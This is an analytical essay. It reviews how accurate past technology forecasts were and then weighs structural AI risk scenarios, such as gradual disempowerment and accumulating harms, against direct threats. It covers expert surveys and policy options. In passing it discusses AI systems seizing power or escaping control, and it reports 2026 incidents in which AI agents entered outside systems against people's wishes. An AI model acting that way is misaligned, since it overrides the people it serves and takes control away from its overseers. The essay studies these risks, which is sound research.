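| Work and income | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Place (cities, streets and travel) | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Learning | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Shopping, banking, crime and copyright | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
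| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Among the larger groups, forecasts about family and leisure were the most accurate, but two of the three correct ones didn't say how large the effect would be, which made them easier to satisfy. Privacy has only one entry. Counting the 2018 forecast that governments would use AI to watch dissidents would make two, and both were right.

The share of forecasts that cannot be judged right or wrong depends heavily on what they predicted. Forecasts about home computer networks mostly concerned things that somebody counts, such as ballots, bank branches and pupils taught at home. Intelligence, depression and political division, which are hard to measure or to trace to one cause, came up more often in forecasts about the internet.

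### Function, device and incentive

Forecasters may do better when they start from what a technology lets people do, or from who would gain by it, than when they start from the machine itself. In the late 1860s and 1870s, for example, enthusiasts focused on the telegraph's speed and expected undersea cables to prevent wars by helping governments communicate. Governments instead used the cables for their own belligerent ends and created at least as many conflicts as they resolved, according to *Taking Apart the ‘Roads Ahead’* (Gooday, 1998).

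Claude Fischer objected to this kind of reasoning in his history of the telephone. According to Reagle's *Claude Fischer and Raymond Williams*, Fischer thought writers wrongly assume that a machine's properties pass to its users. A car is fast, but its owner may use it for a leisurely trip with many stops.

Reasoning from a technology's function is not enough to make a forecast accurate, though. In the 1982 study of home computer networks, it worked well for privacy and tailored news but badly for electronic referendums and goods made to order. Of the study's nine forecasts, two were right, three were partly right and four were wrong.

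Incentives help to explain the difference. Companies could make money from records of what households looked at. Legislators had little reason to hand routine decisions to voters, and manufacturers could usually make standard goods more cheaply than custom ones. A technology's functions determine what people can do with it, and incentives help forecasters judge which of those uses somebody will pay for. Franck's group forecast the nuclear arms race by asking what frightened governments would do, and Wells forecast the suburbs partly by asking which families would want to move.

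However, it is easy to find an incentive behind a success in hindsight. A fair test would have judges classify the reasoning in old forecasts without knowing how the forecasts turned out. Incentives are also hard to see in advance. Telephone companies stood to profit from customers who chatted, but discouraged them for decades. Gooday doubts that even an expert in anthropology, electronics, advertising and business could have looked at the Altair 8800, a 1975 computer kit for hobbyists, and predicted the uses that would lead millions of people to buy personal computers.

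### Direction is easier than size, but perhaps not by much

Of the 20 wrong forecasts of side effects, seven got the direction wrong, twelve overestimated the size of the effect, and one, Hinton's forecast about radiologists, got the timing wrong. Forecasters therefore got the direction right in as many as 36 of the 43 decidable cases. But for some of the twelve overestimates, there is little sign of any movement in the predicted direction. If all twelve also count as failures of direction, the figure falls to 24 of 43, or 56%, which is hardly better than chance.

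A forecaster can also avoid this test by predicting effects in both directions. In a 1993 magazine article collected by Elon University, Howard Rheingold said that every new communication technology "brings people together in new ways and distances them in others". That is probably true, but almost any outcome would be consistent with it.

The evidence that forecasters exaggerate the size of social effects is stronger. In *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, Anderson and Stoneman (2009) used daily diaries kept by people in four developed countries between the 1970s and the early 2000s. The average time people spent working, socialising, reading and watching television hardly changed as the internet and mobile phones spread. They compare the usual way of forecasting to snooker, with the technology as a ball that knocks society onto a new course.

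Averages can hide changes within smaller groups. In a survey of the 2005 British election, people who used the internet more for political information were more likely to vote, but only if they had little interest in politics. Effects may also take time to appear. In another British study, internet use had no clear link with socialising in the first year, but over two years each extra hour online was associated with about six fewer minutes of social activity. All these data predate the widespread use of smartphones.

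Expectations often shrink as people gain experience. *Failed technology futures* (Geels and Smit, 2000) examines old ideas of how information technology would affect traffic and describes a shift from sweeping promises to more modest ones. Three of the eight correct forecasts of side effects were that a large change other people expected would not happen: the 1966 Commission's on jobs, the experts' on tolerance, and Simon and colleagues' on AI-made misinformation. But Wise found that predictions of continuity did no better than predictions of change, so doubting that a large change will happen is not a reliable method either.

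### Effects that depend on content, law or a business model

Television lowered voter turnout in the United States and raised it in Norway. No one could have predicted both results from the technology alone, because the effect also depended on the programmes. Similarly, Estonians vote from home and most Americans do not, although both have the technology.

Forecasts of this kind are more accurate when the business model already exists. Farr had commercial radio as a guide to television, but nobody in 1982 had comparable evidence about electronic referendums.

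A conditional forecast would avoid some of these errors. A forecaster in 1945 could have written that fewer people would vote in local races if television was mostly entertainment and drew them away from local newspapers. That forecast would have fitted the American evidence without being refuted by the evidence from Norway. But the forecaster would have had to think of the right condition, which television's early forecasters did not do.

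### Long chains and alternative routes

A forecast that depends on a long chain of events can be unlikely to come true even when each step is likely. If five things must happen in turn, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

In several cases, the first predicted effect occurred but a later one that was supposed to follow from it did not. Television took children's time from reading, but they did not become worse readers. Machines raised output per hour in the 1960s, but employers kept adding jobs. According to most of the commentary in the Elon University database of early internet predictions, people would have larger social networks, and this would "enhance trust in society". Many people's networks grew, but Americans are no more likely to say that most people can be trusted than they were in the early 1990s.

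A forecast is more likely to come true when several routes lead to the outcome it predicts. If there are three independent routes and each has a 33% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. This helps to explain why so many forecasts were partly right. Entertainment reached homes by radio instead of telephone, lectures arrived mainly through the internet instead of television, and it took a pandemic, as well as the network, to send office workers home.

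The 70% figure requires the routes to be independent. If three five-step routes share their first four steps and differ only in the last, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. A critic can also make any forecast look unlikely by dividing it into more steps without raising the probability of each one, and a supporter can make it look likely by counting one route three times.

The cases give only weak support to the idea that forecasts are more accurate when they depend on short chains of events. The warnings about terrorist attacks and AI-made election fakes described short chains but were false alarms. Franck's forecast depended on several governments reacting to one another, and it was right, probably because each reaction was close to certain. If each of five steps has a 97% chance of happening, there is still an 86% chance that all five will. The probability of the least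 likely step can therefore matter more than the number of steps.

### What insiders left out

Inventors and early insiders, such as Sarnoff and the internet's builders, wrote mostly about benefits, often because they had something to sell or wanted funding. Gooday compares the industry's forecasts to horoscopes because they give customers and investors a clear sense of the future, and hardly anyone checks them later.

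Insiders missed commercial opportunities as well as harms, so self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. Bill Gates did not predict the boom that forced Microsoft to reorganise its software business around the internet, so he had to rewrite his book *The Road Ahead* a year after it first appeared.

Some insiders did warn of harms. Paul Baran worried about political division, and Franck's group worried about the bomb it had helped build. The group was trying to change a decision, so it had a reason to describe harms. Developers' silence about a harm is weak evidence that it will not occur.

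### The same alarm with each new medium

Public debate has tended to make the opposite error, overstating harm. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films, and compared them to alcoholics. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency. Legislators restricted the comics, but young people remained aggressive, and critics later blamed television, video games and music lyrics.

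The psychologist Amy Orben tells this history in an article on why such worries return. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a cycle with four stages:

1. People link a new technology to something that already worries them, often about children.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists have no theory that carries over from earlier media, so they start again with the same basic questions.
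4. Before they can give useful answers, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves to it.

At first, researchers treat a new medium as one thing and all children as alike. Later they distinguish between kinds of content and kinds of children, as they did with television, but they start over with the next medium.

A sceptic could use this history to estimate the probability that a new alarm is true. Suppose people raised the same alarm about five new media and were wrong every time. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary true alarm and one imaginary false alarm to the record, which gives the sixth alarm a 1 in 7 chance, or about 14%, of being true. That is low, but not negligible if the feared harm would affect a whole generation.

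In Orben's account, evidence never settled any of these worries, although the sceptic's calculation also assumes that it did. People stopped worrying about radio because they had begun to worry about something else, not because researchers had shown radio to be harmless.

An alarm raised about many technologies can also be right about one of them. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, listed earlier inventions that had frightened parents as radio did, including films, the telephone, cheap paperbacks and the car. Road traffic now kills more than a million people a year. Fears about television were not entirely wrong either, since commercial channels appear to have harmed boys' cognitive ability in Norway. The history of past alarms justifies some initial doubt about the next one, but evidence about the particular technology should count for more.

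### Effects nobody forecast

Television's two unforeseen effects, on turnout in the United States and on support for populists in Italy, are known only because economists looked for them decades later, and there are probably others that nobody has found.

Forecasters often imagine new machines in an unchanged society. In *Asking the wrong questions*, Evans (2017) recalls a grandfather who had predicted "half of our world" but could not imagine, in the 1950s, why his daughter wanted to work. Evans notes the same problem in old science fiction, where only men fly rockets and travellers between the stars carry paper tickets. Wells and the official labour-force projections also underestimated how many women would take jobs.

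An effect can remain unforeseen even when scientists know most of the relevant facts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators, are an environmental example. Industrial researchers had patented them by 1930 as a safe, non-flammable coolant. By 1934, according to Andrews, scientists had confirmed that the ozone layer existed and protected life from ultraviolet radiation. But no one linked CFCs to ozone damage until 1974.

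Reviews of past forecasts seldom count events that forecasters missed. *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union's security research institute (EUISS) of its field's mistakes, considered only predictions that had failed and deliberately left out missed events such as the Arab Spring and Brexit.

Unforeseen effects can make up much of the danger from a technology. At a hit rate of 50%, forecasters miss one effect for every one they correctly predict. At 25%, they miss three. The true rate for side effects is unknown. But some of the missed effects will be harmless or even welcome, and a society that prepared for every imaginable surprise would waste a lot of money.

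### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the practical problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". By then, other technologies, businesses and habits depend on the technology.

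Because he thought early prediction was hopeless, Collingridge recommended choices that would be easy to reverse. Several small power stations, for example, are easier to abandon than one very large one. The philosopher Marvin Croy objected that following this advice requires the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Flexibility costs money, and Croy points out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Croy thought some effects were easier to predict than others. For instance, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to foresee than those of a petrol car in 1908.

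Collingridge used the car of 1908 as an example of a technology that was easy to change but whose effects were impossible to predict. A House of Lords debate from July of that year supports him only in part (UK Parliament, 1908). Lord Willoughby, who opened it, complained of dust, accidents, the effect on horse-breeding and the anger of poor villagers at rich drivers. Neither he nor Lord Montagu, the keen motorist who replied, mentioned suburbs or city air. But Wells had already predicted that faster travel would make cities spread, and had complained about exhaust fumes. Nobody knew how exhaust turned into smog until a scientist in Los Angeles worked it out in the 1950s.

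Cars were not easy to regulate in 1908 either. Britain had only about 60,000 cars, but Willoughby already called the motor industry "very powerful" and said that the 20-mile-an-hour speed limit had proved impossible to enforce on open roads. The government had no new law ready.

Later control was sometimes effective. New American cars emit about 99% less of the common pollutants than those of the 1960s, but the spread of suburbs has not been reversed. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, regulators do best when harm comes from a known flow of material, such as exhaust gas, and have more trouble when it depends on how people and institutions adapt. A few manufacturers could redesign the engine, but no one could cheaply move millions of houses, shops and workplaces.

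People recognized the threat to privacy on home networks early. The 1967 Daedalus issue on the year 2000 included an essay by the law professor Harry Kalven on the future of privacy. The 1982 study warned of its loss when hardly any American households had a terminal, so the harm should have been easy to control.

Legislators acted early, but with limited success. In 1984 the US Congress restricted what cable television companies could do with information about their subscribers, but the law did not cover the websites that later collected far more information. The European Union adopted general rules on personal data in 1995, before most homes were online. Advertisers tracked Europeans across the web anyway, and stricter rules took effect only in 2018. Early knowledge and early laws did not prevent the data collection because companies had a strong incentive to continue and regulators did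 too little to stop them.

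## How much weight structural AI risk scenarios deserve beside direct threat models

Advertisers tracked people across the web because it was profitable, and the tracking would have continued even if any one company had stopped. Some researchers expect AI to cause harms of this kind on a much larger scale. Governments and charities have to decide how seriously to take these warnings relative to other researchers' warnings about AI-assisted attacks or AI systems that act against their operators.

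### How AI could do harm without an attack or an accident

Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave nuclear deterrence as an example of structural risk. Deterrence depends on each nuclear power being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines much easier to find, a government might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to use them first in a crisis, even if it wanted peace. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. They compared this kind of risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the slide.

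They said it remained to be seen how plausible the scenario was and gave it no probability or date, so it is not a forecast by the tests used here. It would become one if somebody predicted, for example, that a nuclear power would put more of its missiles on alert by 2035 because it feared AI-assisted tracking.

The best-known argument for gradual disempowerment comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In slightly simplified form, it has five steps:

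1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present. People vote and choose what to buy, but these systems also need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most tasks. Companies and governments that keep relying on people lose ground to those that don't.
3. As these systems come to need people less, they have less reason to serve them.
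4. The problem spreads. For example, companies that have grown rich by replacing workers use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
5. People can no longer command resources or affect important decisions, and in the worst case they cannot meet their basic needs.

Governments could come to depend less on their citizens without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and his co-authors point to states funded by oil, which depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. They expect a government funded by taxes on AI companies to behave similarly. But Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the outcome may depend on how strong a country's institutions are when the money arrives.

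The early steps would leave evidence. Kulveit and colleagues say workers have received about 60% of American national income for more than a century. A fall towards zero would strongly support their account, as would AI systems making most major corporate decisions. The final step is harder to check. In a milder version they describe, the economy booms and people live well but lose their say in how it runs, which ordinary statistics could miss. They also say the loss would be permanent, which nobody could confirm for a very long time.

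They set no date, but Andrew Critch, whom they cite, did. In 2024 he gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to human extinction, and he placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. His forecast is specific enough to score, but people could score it only if the extinction did not happen.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that many smaller harms could weaken society so much that a shock causes a sudden collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made people distrust what they see and hear, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments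 are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

If a cyberattack were followed by a collapse, historians could confirm her hypothesis only by showing that the earlier harms had left societies unable to survive an attack they could otherwise have survived. She does not say how much weakening would be too much, so it is hard to know what would refute the hypothesis. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and answers that today's world is much more connected, citing the spread of Covid-19. The pandemic disrupted economies everywhere, but most recovered within a few years, so it also shows that connected societies can be resilient.

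### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh for describing societies that slide towards disaster without a serious fight. In their scenarios, he argues, almost every feedback makes matters worse. He identifies several social mechanisms that could slow or reverse the process:

- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe AI will do, even before it does it.
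- **Mobilisation.** Those who lose work or freedom can organise, as can those who profit from AI.
- **Different institutions.** The United States, China and the European Union regulate AI differently, so they are unlikely to follow the same path.
- **Resistance to control.** People who feel that something is limiting their freedom often try to win it back.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean that the public expects very powerful AI and responds strongly enough to redirect AI's development before such AI arrives. In that case, a warning about disempowerment could turn out to be wrong because people acted on it.

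His examples show that people resist new machines, but not that they usually succeed. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s, yet both machines spread. In 2023, Hollywood writers did win limits on the use of AI, by withholding work the studios still needed. Kulveit and his co-authors expect this kind of leverage to disappear.

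Neither they nor Kasirzadeh appears to have replied to Jedlička's paper, but some of their earlier arguments apply to it. The 2025 paper says that a government with advanced AI might predict and suppress unrest before it became a threat. Such a government would also need fewer human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a blog post from the same year, Kulveit complains that critics keep shifting the problem from one system to another. They say the state will make up for lost wages, democratic culture will keep the state honest, and economics or government will take care of culture. He writes that each answer is reasonable, but that all three systems would be weakening for the same reason.

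Jedlička's point about different countries is harder to answer. Kulveit's group describes a global loss of influence, so one large country that kept its people in charge would be an important exception. They reply that such a country might give up much of AI's economic benefit and fall behind. This is plausible, but it assumes that keeping people in charge is very expensive, and nobody has measured the cost.

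Jedlička concedes that he does not offer a complete predictive model, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. He also warns that past societies' success in correcting their mistakes does not guarantee success against something more intelligent than people. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but it does not show that the outcome would be safer.

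*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, questions the economic argument instead. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and land, and capable AI could invest for them. Governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The likely result would be extreme inequality, with a small group still in control. The notes include a guess that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does what its developers intend, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and a strong reason to cooperate.

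One weakness in this argument is that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights. Formal authority can also outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he does not decide how to spend them. (English kings lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, though, which was hardly gradual.)

For most people, it might make little difference whether AI systems or a few hundred owners made the decisions, so doubting that everyone would lose power is a poor reason to ignore scenarios in which nearly everyone does.

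*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different problem, which is that the argument assumes today's institutions serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If they don't, governments may be relying on safeguards that already work badly.

### What 272 specialists expected by 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compared structural and direct risks on a single scale. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed its three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

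The specialists considered 24 kinds of risk. Each person estimated the severity only of risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. They made each estimate twice, once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" measures that were worth their cost.

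The table shows the average chance they gave to a catastrophe. The second column labels each risk as direct or structural using the definitions used here, because Saeri's team did not sort the risks that way.

| Risk | Type | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | Mostly direct | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Direct | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | Structural | 18.0% | 11% |
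| AI pursuing the wrong goals | Direct | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | Structural | 16.6% | 7% |

The specialists gave structural risks nearly as much weight as direct ones. The 95% intervals overlap, at 15% to 28% for weapons and cyberattacks and 12% to 25% for concentration of power, so the order in the table means little. When all the specialists chose their three most concerning risks, 27% included weapons and cyberattacks and 24% included concentration of power.

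They thought new measures would do less about concentration of power than about competition. One specialist explained that the organisations building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

These figures measure opinion, and specialists, including the terrorism experts surveyed in 2006, have been badly wrong about catastrophes before. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, their participants were not forecasters with a known record, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The scale also treats a $100 billion loss as equal to a million deaths, even though the loss would be temporary and the deaths far worse.

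The study probably favoured direct risks, because five years is a short time for a gradual process and Saeri's group suspects that people find it easier to imagine a catastrophic attack than a catastrophic social change. On the other hand, the study defined competition as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so accidents and attacks would cause much of the harm it attributed to competition.

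### The case for a discount, with illustrative numbers

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) finds that optimists and pessimists about AI seldom disagree about present facts. It uses language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On jobs and human extinction, the guests disagreed mainly about what would happen and what would cause it. The guests of one podcast may not be typical, but if the dispute is largely about forecasts, the past accuracy of similar forecasts is relevant.

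The case for a discount is that people have often warned of social harms that did not happen, so another such warning is weak evidence. Bayes' rule shows how weak. If *p* is the chance of a harm before anyone warns of it, *h* is the share of real harms that forecasters warn of, and *f* is the share of unreal harms that they warn of, then:

chance that the harm is real, given a warning = *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

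The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible social harms are real, so *p* is 10%. Forecasters warn of 60% of the real harms, which is 60 warnings, and 30% of the 900 unreal ones, another 270. Only 60 of the 330 warnings are true, so a warning raises the chance that a harm is real from 10% to about 18%. If forecasters warned of only 10% of the unreal harms, there would be 90 false warnings, and a warning would raise the chance to 40%.

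The table repeats the calculation for other starting points, with *h* at 60% throughout.

| Chance before the warning | After it, if *f* is 30% | After it, if *f* is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 10% | 18% | 40% |
| 30% | 46% | 72% |

Someone who believes that forecasters of structural harm raise many more false alarms than forecasters of attacks should therefore give warnings of structural harm less weight. But how probable a person thought the harm was before hearing the warning matters at least as much, because two people who agree completely about forecasters' accuracy can still end up with estimates of 2% and 46%.

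A lack of warnings from forecasters would not be very reassuring either. With *f* at 30%, 40 of the 670 harms that nobody warned of (about 6%) would be real, compared with 10% at the start.

Several people making the same argument should not count as several warnings. Two independent warnings would raise the chance from 10% to 31% if *f* were 30%. But Kulveit's group cites Kasirzadeh, and both build on earlier writing about AI, so their two papers together should raise the chance by less.

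### Which numbers history can supply

Past forecasts give a rough idea of how often warnings about side effects and direct dangers turn out to be right. Of the side-effect forecasts scored in earlier sections, 18 were clearly warnings of harm or lost work. Twelve of these can be judged, and five (42%) were at least partly right. Among forecasts of direct dangers, seven of 11 (64%) were at least partly right.

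This is weak evidence for a discount. If one verdict in each group had been different, the figures could have been 50% and 55%. The warnings are not a random sample, and some of the correct ones predicted modest harms, such as children spending less time reading. No forecaster in either group correctly predicted a catastrophe on the scale that writers about AI now fear. The record is therefore a reason for caution about the largest claims on both sides.

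The share of warnings that proved correct cannot directly replace *f* in the formula. In the example, forecasters warned of 30% of unreal harms, but 82% of their warnings were false because unreal harms were much more common than real ones. To estimate *f*, researchers would need a list of harms that could have happened but did not, and such a list could be extended indefinitely. Nobody has the full list of effects needed to estimate *h*, the hit rate for harms.

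History helps least in estimating *p*, the chance of the harm before any warning. No earlier technology could do most of the work that people do, so there are no comparable cases to count.

It is reasonable to give slightly less weight to the details of structural scenarios, particularly their dates and the size of the harm. But the evidence does not justify treating structural risks as a whole as much less likely than direct ones.

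### Objections to the discount

Some defenders of structural scenarios accept that any particular story is probably wrong but argue that some serious harm may still be likely. They are right that small probabilities add up. If ten independent structural harms each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 26%, and harms nobody had thought of would raise it further.

However, this argument does not show that the total is high, because somebody still has to justify the 3%. It also applies to attacks and accidents, which can happen in unexpected ways too. The argument matters mainly for spending decisions. If each scenario is unlikely but the total risk is high, money is better spent on measures that help in many scenarios than on an elaborate defence against one.

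Another objection is that severity matters as well as probability. In the illustrative example, frequent false alarms cut the chance of a harm from 40% to 18%. A harm 2.2 times as bad would offset that reduction, and a permanent loss of human influence would be far worse than most accidents. But estimates of severity are forecasts too, and most of the failed forecasts overestimated the size of the change. Some direct scenarios, such as an AI system seizing power, would also be permanent.

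Researchers disagree about whether gradual harms are easier to reverse than sudden ones. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for postponing most work on the problem, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process could damage the means by which societies correct mistakes. The car, one of David Collingridge's examples, supports both views, since regulators cleaned up its exhaust but never reversed the growth of suburbs.

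A stronger objection is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, may also be able to do the new work that displaced people move into. Old warnings failed because people could move into such work, so the false alarms of the 1960s would then be poor evidence about AI.

This objection weakens the discount but doesn't make disempowerment likely. If earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI, then the examples that support the structural scenarios, such as oil states, are also less useful. Besides changing jobs, people can adapt by taxing, regulating or sharing ownership of AI companies while they still control governments. The objection is strongest if AI does nearly all valuable work and governments have been slow to respond.

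Finally, structural and direct risks are often connected. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a careful AI company has a 4% chance of a serious accident each year, but competition raises it to 8%. An accident would count as a direct harm, yet ending the race would halve the risk. The Uber crash had this pattern, because engineers under competitive pressure had switched off the emergency brake. Kasirzadeh's collapse scenario begins with a cyberattack, and Kulveit thinks that gradual disempowerment would make coups more likely. He also agrees that gradual disempowerment matters most if AI does not suddenly escape control first.

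The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems are direct evidence that AI can act against people's wishes. They are not evidence for gradual disempowerment, but structural pressure will make more such incidents likely if competition leads companies to give these agents more access before they are reliable.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who examined the use of AI in the 2024 elections, would rely less on forecasts of any kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that governments should make reducing uncertainty a major goal and protect society against catastrophic risks mainly by making it more resilient. They fear that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make matters much worse if such AI turned out not to be the problem.

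Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises proposals in four groups: those that would protect democratic institutions, those that would build the technical and political skills that good defences require, those that would help however AI develops, and those that assume people will keep control of AI.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, restates the case for resilience over trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading. Stopping the spread depends on a single barrier, such as control over a few companies, and fails completely if anyone gets past it. Resilience puts defences in many parts of society. For example, a hospital with good backups can recover from a cyberattack whether or not AI wrote the code. According to a summary by Downes, Kapoor also objects that extraordinary measures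 restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, before anyone has demonstrated that harm.

This approach fits the history of side effects well, because a government could have invested in useful measures without knowing which forecast was correct. Better local news would have helped whether the new medium turned out to be television or the internet, and disability insurance helped displaced factory workers even though it wasn't designed for them.

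But resilience still requires some prediction, because a government cannot strengthen everything and has to guess where damage will occur. Defences can also fail together. If hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same AI system for their security, one flaw could disable all of them, as one tsunami disabled several backup generators at Fukushima.

The most serious problem may be that resilience takes too long to build. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, and predicts a development within two to ten years that will cause a profound jump in capabilities. The European Union took 23 years to move from its first general rules on personal data to the stricter ones of 2018. At that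 pace, resilience would come after the jump the AI Futures Project expects.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience because it requires ordinary policymaking to work better and many more people to act. Rules for a few AI companies are easier to justify. They warn that if governments do not invest, they may later have to use extraordinary measures anyway.

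Gradual disempowerment would be especially difficult to handle through resilience, because AI could weaken the people and institutions that need to respond.

### Spending, monitoring and law

The views differ most clearly in what they would have governments and funders do.

| View | Spending | Monitoring | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats first | Security, testing and control of AI systems | Dangerous abilities and incidents | Strict rules for the most capable AI |
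| Gradual disempowerment | Research on keeping people influential; support for human work | Workers' share of income; decisions made by AI | Human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, limits on what AI can own |
| Accumulating harms | As much research on how harms combine as on sudden takeover | Regulators in each sector, sharing data | Central control of advanced AI, plus rules for each sector |
| Resilience | Defences throughout society | Evidence of actual harm | Mostly ordinary regulation |

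Research on structural risks is one of the cheaper options. In 2025 Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists were taking gradual disempowerment seriously. If that was roughly right, another million dollars could add a lot to our knowledge of it, and would probably make less difference in a field where many people already work. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted more historians and social scientists to study AI, because these researchers know how bad outcomes can arise without anyone intending them.

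Monitoring could do more than further argument to settle how likely these scenarios are. For example, a hypothetical indicator might appear in 80% of cases where the harm was coming and 20% of cases where it was not. Seeing it would raise the illustrative 18% chance used earlier to 47%, and not seeing it would lower that chance to about 5%.

Good indicators will be hard to find. Workers' share of income could fall for reasons other than AI, and heavy use of AI does not necessarily mean that people have lost control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, accepts that someone who follows a chatbot's advice may be acting sensibly, and is concerned instead with people who come away with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not their own. The study also suggests a link with gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI outcompete people working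 without AI, but produce work that reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from what people want. Researchers could test for this by giving both groups the same task and comparing the results.

Waiting for clear evidence is also risky. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* stresses that policymakers will have to make decisions while AI is changing quickly and much remains uncertain. They could start with measures that are fairly cheap and help against both direct and structural risks, such as collecting better data, testing AI systems and requiring companies to report incidents. Heavy taxes on AI or bans on its use in whole professions would be very expensive if the warning were false. A legislature could draft such laws in advance and tie them to agreed indicators, so that it would not have to start work after the damage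 was visible.

National laws will not be enough where countries are competing. Kulveit's group expects limits on AI to be only a stopgap, because the incentive to evade them or move elsewhere grows with the value of the forbidden use. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what an international agreement would need: a shared definition of the problem, agreed limits, technical means of checking them, and credible punishment for those who break them. Countries have managed this before, notably in the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals. But inspectors can measure a gas in the air, and there is no comparable way to measure how much influence people have over their own government.
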